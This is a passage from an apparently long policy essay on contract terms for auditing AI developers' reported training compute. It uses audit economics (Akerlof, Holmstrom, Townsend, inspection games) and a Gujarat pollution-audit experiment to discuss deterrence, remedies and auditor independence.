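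| 2. Records | No adequate answer; hours short by more than 10% or 1 million chip-hours, whichever is smaller; FLOP estimates more than a factor of two apart; random selection | Provide the job log and invoices, and authorise every host to confirm the hours | 15 working days |
| 3. Inspection | More than 5% of the hours or 500,000 chip-hours still unexplained, whichever is smaller; missing or altered records; a specific report from staff | Let an independent auditor search the systems and interview engineers | 5 working days after notice |
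| 4. Correction | The auditor finds that the report was materially wrong | Correct it, tell everyone who received it and accept closer checks for two years | 10 working days after the finding |

The first step covers totals for which the 30% margin leaves it unclear whether a model is above or below the EU threshold. A developer in that range hasn't done anything suspicious, so the contract should treat the request for measured utilisation as routine. The request also addresses a weakness of chip-hours, since a developer could report its hours correctly but understate its utilisation.

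In the earlier case of the 8,000 rented chips, the developer listed 7 million of about 11.5 million chip-hours. That gap is large enough for the auditor to go straight to the second step. If the job log and the host's records account for 3.2 million hours of inference and 1.1 million idle hours, about 220,000 hours, or 2%, remain unexplained, and the inquiry ends without a site visit. If the log for one block of 2,000 chips were missing instead, the auditor could visit the site.

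Escalating in steps also has a drawback, because the first question warns a dishonest developer. The duty to preserve records should therefore begin with that question, and the auditor should get the cloud provider's figures before asking it. The auditor may also be wise to ask the developer for its compute hours before revealing what the provider recorded. Otherwise the developer can work out an explanation that fits the provider's figures.

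Late reports rarely justify an inspection, but a developer shouldn't gain from delay. Suppliers on UK government agreements must report information such as their sales, which determine a charge they owe. Crown Commercial Service's *MI admin fees and default charges* describes a default charge for missing or faulty information. Once the supplier provides correct information, it gets back any overpayment, less administrative fees, or pays the shortfall with interest.

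A compute contract could use a default figure in a similar way. Until the developer in the running example reported, the customer would assume that all 10,000 chips had run at full speed and treat the model as having used 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP in training. The developer could replace the default at any time by reporting.

For reports on use, the running score for token counts could replace the percentages, because it limits the chance of ever flagging an honest provider to 5%.

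### Who pays when the report was wrong

Licence agreements commonly make the reporting company pay for the audit if it underpaid by more than about 5%, according to IPWatchdog's *Are Your IP License Agreements Undervalued?* (2022) and Law Journal Newsletters (2021). Below that level, the party that requested the audit usually pays. The rule discourages pointless audits without charging the company for an audit that finds only a small mistake.

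A University of California licence quoted by Law Insider applies the same 5% limit to each year separately, so a company can't offset a year above the limit with one below it. A compute contract should likewise test each training run separately. Otherwise, a developer could understate the compute for a large model and offset the error by overstating the compute for a small, harmless one.

Software companies may charge more than the normal price for unlicensed use. Under Microsoft's standard customer agreement, a customer must buy licences for any unlicensed use. If unlicensed use is at least 5% of the total, the customer must also reimburse the cost of the check and pay 125% of the normal price for the missing licences. A company that has 1,000 licences but uses 1,060 has about 5.7% unlicensed use, so it would pay for the check and buy the missing 60 licences for the price of 75.

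The European Commission's 2023 draft has no percentage limit. The public buyer pays any auditor it hires and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its own costs. If the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations, the supplier loses that fee but doesn't pay for the auditor. This is gentler than the licence rule when the error is large and arguably harsher when it is trivial.

For training compute, a 5% limit would be reasonable for chip-hours but too strict for FLOP. The developer could pay if the true hours exceeded the reported hours by more than 5%, or if the true FLOP exceeded the reported total by more than 30%. It should also pay if it withheld records, whatever the final figure.

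Royalty audits can uncover more money than they cost. Over 14 years, the University of California's audits found about $6.6 million in underpayments at a net cost of $591,000. By contrast, a customer whose compute audit finds an extra 3 × 10^24 FLOP is owed nothing for it unless the contract sets an amount. Many customers may therefore never use their audit rights, especially if they have to pay for the audit in advance.

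### Random audits and reports from staff

Many triggers depend on information from the provider, which calculates the FLOP total, decides which incidents to report and signs the self-audit certificate. If the provider consistently leaves a training run out of all three, none of them will trigger an audit. A cloud company's records help, but they don't cover sites outside its network or providers that train on their own chips.

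Random audits don't need a warning sign. If each quarterly report has a 10% chance of selection, a developer that misreports every quarter has about a 34% chance of an audit within a year and 72% within three years. The chance of getting caught is lower, because the auditor must also find the error. Random checks should include developers that report totals far below the threshold, since a threshold trigger would never select them. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks of these developers' models based on how the models perform in tests.

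Random audits can also show how well the other triggers work. If a random audit finds a serious error that no other trigger caught, at least one of those triggers is too weak. Customers of the same provider could pool their results, because a single customer would probably have too few audits to learn much.

An auditor who randomly samples only declared data centres can't find an undeclared one, but an employee may know about it. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), an international study by an association of fraud examiners, tips first revealed 43% of frauds, and employees provided 55% of those tips. Internal audits first revealed 15% of frauds, and external audits about 2%.

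These figures come from 2,402 known cases, according to ACFE, so they don't count undiscovered frauds. Most also involved people taking money or property from their own employer. Staff may be less willing to report misconduct that benefits the company, especially if they own shares in it. Even so, the figures are a good reason not to rely on outside auditors alone.

Among organisations that suffered fraud, those with formal reporting channels lost a median of $100,000 and took a median of 11 months to discover it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without. Organisations with these channels may also be better run in other ways, so the channels probably don't explain the whole difference. People who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. In a case of false compute reporting, that supervisor might be the person who prepared the figure, so a contract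 should give staff a direct route to the independent auditor.

Erben and colleagues want whistleblower protection to cover employees of cloud providers as well as those of model developers. They note that the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU rules. A false statement to a private customer may not breach those rules, so the contract should add its own protection. The provider could promise not to retaliate against staff who speak to the auditor, and to release them from confidentiality duties when they do. Because employees aren't parties to the contract, it should also give them the right to enforce that promise. The EU's data-transfer clauses give a similar right to people whose data a company transfers.

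A complaint should lead to an inspection only if it identifies something the auditor can check, such as a run, a site or a date. A vaguer complaint could still lead to questions, as long as the questions don't reveal who complained.

Random audits help protect a person who complains, because an unexpected visit doesn't have to mean that someone complained. If the parties base the random draw for audits on published lottery numbers, the provider can verify that the draw was random, but it can also tell when an audit wasn't part of the draw and start looking for who complained. It is probably safer to have a neutral third party make the draw in private and to let the auditor keep the reason for each audit confidential.

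## When a better-informed provider has reason to report truthfully

Whether a provider reports truthfully depends on what it would gain from a false report and what it expects to lose if someone finds out. Economists have studied this choice in used-car sales, insurance, lending and arms control, and their results suggest several changes to an ordinary audit clause.

### Four results from economics

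*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives a numerical example of how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Used cars vary in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody buys. The same thing happens at every other price. Akerlof concludes that the losses from dishonesty include the honest business it drives out, as well as the money buyers lose. One remedy is a guarantee, which moves the risk of bad quality to the seller. In an AI contract, the developer could guarantee that its compute report is accurate and pay if it isn't. This costs an honest developer little, but it deters a dishonest one only if somebody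 can check the report.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied conduct that the other party can't see. In one example, a machine repairer's pay depends on how long the machine keeps running, which is partly luck. Even under the best such contract, the repairer makes only half as much effort as the owner would get by watching, and their combined benefit is a quarter lower. Holmstrom proved that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. The proof ignores the cost of getting the information, so it doesn't justify every sensor. But it is a good reason not to exclude evidence from an audit just for being inconclusive.

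The same paper derives the size of the penalty from the ratio f_a/f, where f is the probability of the observed result and f_a is how fast that probability rises with effort. If more effort would have made the result much less likely, the ratio is strongly negative and the penalty should be large. An audit clause should therefore set a small penalty for a 3% gap in chip-hours, which honest developers will often have, and a large one for an altered job log.

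Checking also costs money, and Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when a lender should pay to check a borrower's report. In one version of the model, only the borrower knows how a project turned out. If the lender doesn't check, the repayment can't depend on the borrower's report, because the borrower would always report the outcome with the smallest repayment. The best contract with predictable audits therefore looks like an ordinary loan, with a fixed repayment and an audit only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay.

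For training compute, the reports to verify are those that let the developer avoid duties. A developer has little reason to overstate its compute and take on the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP. Any figure below the threshold avoids those duties, which is another reason to include reports far below it in random audits. Townsend also showed that random audits can be better than guaranteed ones. A guaranteed audit often deters lying more strongly than necessary, so the lender can lower the chance of an audit, save money and still get truthful reports. Harsher penalties allow the lender to audit less often.

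Game theorists began analysing inspections in the 1960s, when governments were negotiating arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys that work and its later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The inspector cannot check everything, and the other side may falsify its data to hide a violation. Each side tries to anticipate the other. Avenhaus and colleagues explain that the inspector can announce a strategy first and commit to it. A contract can do this by fixing the chance of an audit in advance instead of leaving the customer to decide each year.

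### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a provider gains from a false report, p the chance of an audit, d the chance that the audit finds the falsehood, and F everything the provider loses if it does. The expected loss from lying is p × d × F. A provider that cares only about expected money has no reason to misreport if

p × d × F > G

In a hypothetical case, a developer saves €5 million by falsely reporting a model as just under the EU threshold, and an audit would detect this 80% of the time. If a liability cap limits F to €2 million, the expected loss is €1.6 million even if an audit is certain, so no audit frequency can deter the developer. If F is €100 million, any audit probability above 6.25% is enough to deter it.

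| Loss if found out (F) | Audit chance needed if d = 0.8 | Audit chance needed if d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | No frequency is enough | No frequency is enough |
| €10 million | Above 62.5% | No frequency is enough |
| €25 million | Above 25% | Above 50% |
| €100 million | Above 6.25% | Above 12.5% |

No audit frequency can deter false reports unless F exceeds G/d, here €6.25 million. A customer with excellent audit rights that accepts a €2 million liability cap may discover a false report afterward, but the developer has little reason to report truthfully. Liability for false reports should therefore be exempt from the general cap or have a much higher one. A court may refuse to apply a cap to outright fraud, but the customer would have to prove that the developer knew the report was false.

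A low cap can still deter if many customers receive the same false report. If 50 customers can each claim €2 million and all of them hear about the finding, F is €100 million. A confidentiality clause that stops the auditor from telling the other 49 reduces F to €2 million, and such a clause is easy to overlook.

The relevant audit chance is the total over the period in which someone could still discover the falsehood. If the developer must keep its records for five years, an audit chance of about 1.3% a year adds up to 6.25%. Customers should probably aim higher, because a loss several years away worries managers less than one next quarter.

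The condition also shows the value of committing to audits in advance. Suppose F is €100 million, an audit costs the customer €300,000, and the customer recovers €3 million if it finds a false report. A customer that trusts every report won't pay for an audit, so the developer can lie safely, but if the customer expects lies, it will audit and the developer will tell the truth. In the stable outcome, the developer lies just often enough to make an audit worth its cost, which is 12.5% of the time (€300,000 divided by 80% of €3 million). Raising F doesn't change that share, because the customer responds by auditing less often.

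If the contract instead fixes the audit chance at 10%, the developer's expected loss from lying is €8 million, so it has no reason to lie. The customer must keep paying for audits it expects to find nothing, and it will be tempted to skip them. Neither side should be able to cancel an audit once a neutral third party has randomly selected it.

### What the condition leaves out

An audit can wrongly find that an honest developer's report is false, and the developer then pays the penalty. If e is the chance that an audit makes this error, the condition becomes p × (d − e) × F > G. With e at 5% and F at €100 million, the chance of an audit must rise to about 6.7%. An honest developer would then expect to lose about €330,000 per report, and would raise its price or refuse the clause.

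The contract could reserve the largest losses for developers that knew their report was false or didn't care whether it was. This protects honest developers but makes the case harder to prove. If the auditor can show knowledge or indifference in only half of the cases it would otherwise have found, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the customer needs twice as many audits.

The chance of detection also depends on the size of the lie. In the token-count test described earlier, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a dishonest provider is harder to detect when it adds fewer tokens on average. A provider can therefore add a small overcharge to each of millions of answers, which takes longer to detect than a large one. A customer that estimates d from an obvious falsehood will overestimate how well its audits deter a subtle one.

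Reputation can add to F without court action. Akerlof points out that a brand name lets customers retaliate by buying less in future. This works only if they learn of the falsehood and can buy elsewhere. Reputation can also discourage a developer from correcting an honest mistake if it expects the correction to make the news. A contract should therefore charge little or nothing for an error that the developer finds and reports promptly.

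Employees' incentives can also differ from the company's. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date may gain from a low compute figure, while the company pays the damages two years later, possibly after the engineer has left. Raising F from €25 million to €100 million may not affect that engineer. Personal certification by a senior officer helps because it exposes someone inside the company to part of the loss.

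The biggest omission is harm to people outside the contract. If a model misses safety tests because of a false report and someone uses it for a cyberattack, the victims bear losses that neither party had to consider. The customer may have lost nothing, since the model worked as advertised. Two well-informed companies could therefore sensibly agree on fewer audits and lower liability than would be good for everyone else. This is a strong argument for public enforcement, even if every private contract were well drafted.

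### Remedies that a customer would actually use

F depends on which remedies the contract contains and whether the customer would use them.

| Remedy | What the provider loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price correction | The overcharge | It only puts the provider back where honesty would have left it |
| Damages | The customer's proven loss, or a fixed sum | The loss from a wrong compute figure is hard to prove, and a cap may apply |
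| Suspension | Revenue until the customer resumes | The customer loses the service too |
| Termination | All future revenue from that customer | The customer has to move to another model |
| Referral to a regulator | Time, publicity and possibly a fine | The regulator decides whether to act, and the falsehood must break a law |

A price correction alone can't deter overcharging. The provider repays exactly what it gained, so F equals G and the condition requires p × d to be greater than one, which is impossible. A moderate surcharge isn't much better. If the provider had to repay 125% of the overcharge and audits found 80% of cases, a provider that was sure to be audited would still break even on average. Price corrections are good for settling honest billing errors, but a penalty meant to deter dishonesty has to be several times the gain.

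Damages avoid that limit in principle, but a bank that used a model successfully for a year would struggle to show what it lost from the training compute being 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24. The parties can instead agree on a fixed sum in advance. They should record why accurate reporting matters to the customer, because some courts won't enforce a sum wildly out of proportion to the interest it protects.

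Suspension and termination may be much weaker remedies than they look. Suppose a hospital group has built its record system around one model. Leaving would cost it €8 million and benefit it by perhaps €1 million. The provider knows the hospital group won't leave, so a termination clause adds almost nothing to F in this case.

Outside assessors have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have considerable leverage over the terms. Assessors need the developer's cooperation to see its future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put that access at risk. A customer hoping for early access to the next model could easily feel the same pressure.

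A customer that depends on its provider should prefer remedies that do not require it to make a difficult decision. The contract could have a third party hold part of the fee until an auditor confirms the report. It could also reduce the price automatically from the date of a false report until the provider corrects it. A threat to refer the provider to a regulator is also fairly credible, because the customer can keep using the model during the investigation. The possible fines are far larger than most customers' claims. The customer can make its threat to terminate more credible by testing a second provider's model every year and keeping its data in a portable format.

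Buyers have more power over a provider when they act together. If 40 customers share a €300,000 audit, each pays €7,500, but each would prefer that the other 39 pay for it. The provider could avoid this problem by adding a small audit charge to every invoice. Sharing findings is probably safer for customers than agreeing as a group to stop buying, which could raise competition-law problems. Each customer can then decide separately what to do about a false report, and the provider has to consider how all of them might respond.

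Governments have the best chance of making a threat believable because they buy in large volumes and can change the law. The US government's new AI clause already lets agencies suspend use at any time. But an agency that depends on one model for its daily work may hesitate to suspend it over a disputed compute figure.

### Who chooses, pays and re-checks the auditor

Auditors also have incentives that affect whether they report truthfully. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor is more likely to be hired again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when that arrangement changes.

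The two-year experiment took place in Gujarat, an Indian state where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories had been hiring their own auditors and reported paying them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

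The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning
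- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half

Audits under the old system were very inaccurate. Repeat measurements showed that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were over the limit. Auditors placed 73% of plants in the narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% belonged.

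Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors. But some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of plants just under the boiler limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

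The plants then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's threats were credible because it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Accurate audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

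Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they hadn't randomised it separately. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Gujarat found the results convincing enough to reform its system in 2015, and J-PAL describes software that now assigns auditors at random across the state.

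Some of this should carry over to AI, because the conflict of interest is the same. Suppose an auditor expects €500,000 of future work in return for a lenient report, and faces a 20% chance of a re-check that would expose it 80% of the time. To be deterred, it must stand to lose more than about €3.1 million if exposed. Assigning auditors at random would remove most of the €500,000 incentive.

A second engineer could return to a factory and measure the same chimney, typically within about ten days, but nobody can measure a finished training run again. A second audit team would have to re-examine the same logs, and would miss anything the developer had removed before the first audit. Repeat checks of compute reports are therefore better at exposing a careless or friendly auditor than a developer with false records.

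Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Some will have worked for the developer or a competitor, and others may lack security clearance. The Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized businesses, and their regulator could order them to accept the new system, whereas a private customer has to persuade a much larger company to agree.

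The money could come from insurers, a regulator's fund, business customers or an industry levy. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists these options but recommends none, because there is little evidence about them. For now, a contract could have the provider and its customers pay into a fund before anyone chooses the auditor. An independent body would then pick the auditor from an approved list and pay a fixed fee. If one audit in five is re-checked at €100,000 each, the average cost of an audit rises by €20,000. Of the changes tested in Gujarat, the re-checks would probably be the easiest to copy, since they don't require a large pool of auditors.

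### Voluntary proof and the meaning of silence

Some of these audit rights and reporting duties may be unnecessary if honest providers volunteer proof. Suppose a regulator plans to investigate whichever of five developers it believes used the most training compute. It knows that the true figures are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 × 10^24 FLOP, but not which developer each belongs to. If no developer provides evidence, the regulator assumes that each used the average, 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

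The developer at 2 × 10^24 can improve its position by proving its figure. Once it does, the average for the remaining four rises to 7.5 × 10^24, so the developer at 4 × 10^24 now wants to prove its figure too. The developers at 6 and 8 × 10^24 then prove theirs for the same reason. Only the developer at 12 × 10^24 stays silent, and the regulator can infer its figure from that silence without auditing anyone against their will.

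Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could provide such proof by asking their cloud hosts for data that confirms their compute reports, which the hosts would be free to decline. The approach is voluntary partly because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would struggle to compel a host to answer. For an honest developer that rents its chips, this proof could be cheap and fairly convincing, because the host already has the billing records.

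However, the argument holds only if the audience knows that the developer has the evidence and is free to share it, which is often not the case. If a regulator can't distinguish a developer with something to hide from one that lacks an exact figure or isn't allowed to publish it, the regulator can infer little from silence.

A developer also has reason to prove a figure only if the proof costs less than being believed is worth. It won't spend €50,000 to have a figure confirmed if being believed would bring it only €20,000. The loss from revealing trade secrets can far exceed the cost of the paperwork. A high figure may impress customers but lead a regulator to apply more scrutiny, so a developer that talks to both may prefer to say nothing.

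A provider must also stand to lose something by staying silent. If customers had assumed the worst possible figure for every company in the transparency index that kept its training compute private, more of those companies would presumably have published it. Most customers seem to buy on price and performance, so a developer loses little by withholding the figure.

The evidence must also be complete. A developer that trained a model on several clouds could ask only the provider that billed it the least to confirm the hours it used there. The confirmation would be genuine, but it would cover only a fraction of the training run.

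A contract can supply several of these conditions. Before signing, the customer could ask every provider the same question, such as whether the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and ask every host to confirm the answer. Each provider would sign a list of its hosts and release them from any confidentiality duty that prevents them from answering. The customer would pay for the confirmation, or accept a range instead of an exact figure if the provider is worried about trade secrets. After a deadline, the customer would treat a missing answer as a yes and apply whatever price, testing or audit terms it uses for the largest models, which would give a provider with a smaller model a good reason to reply.
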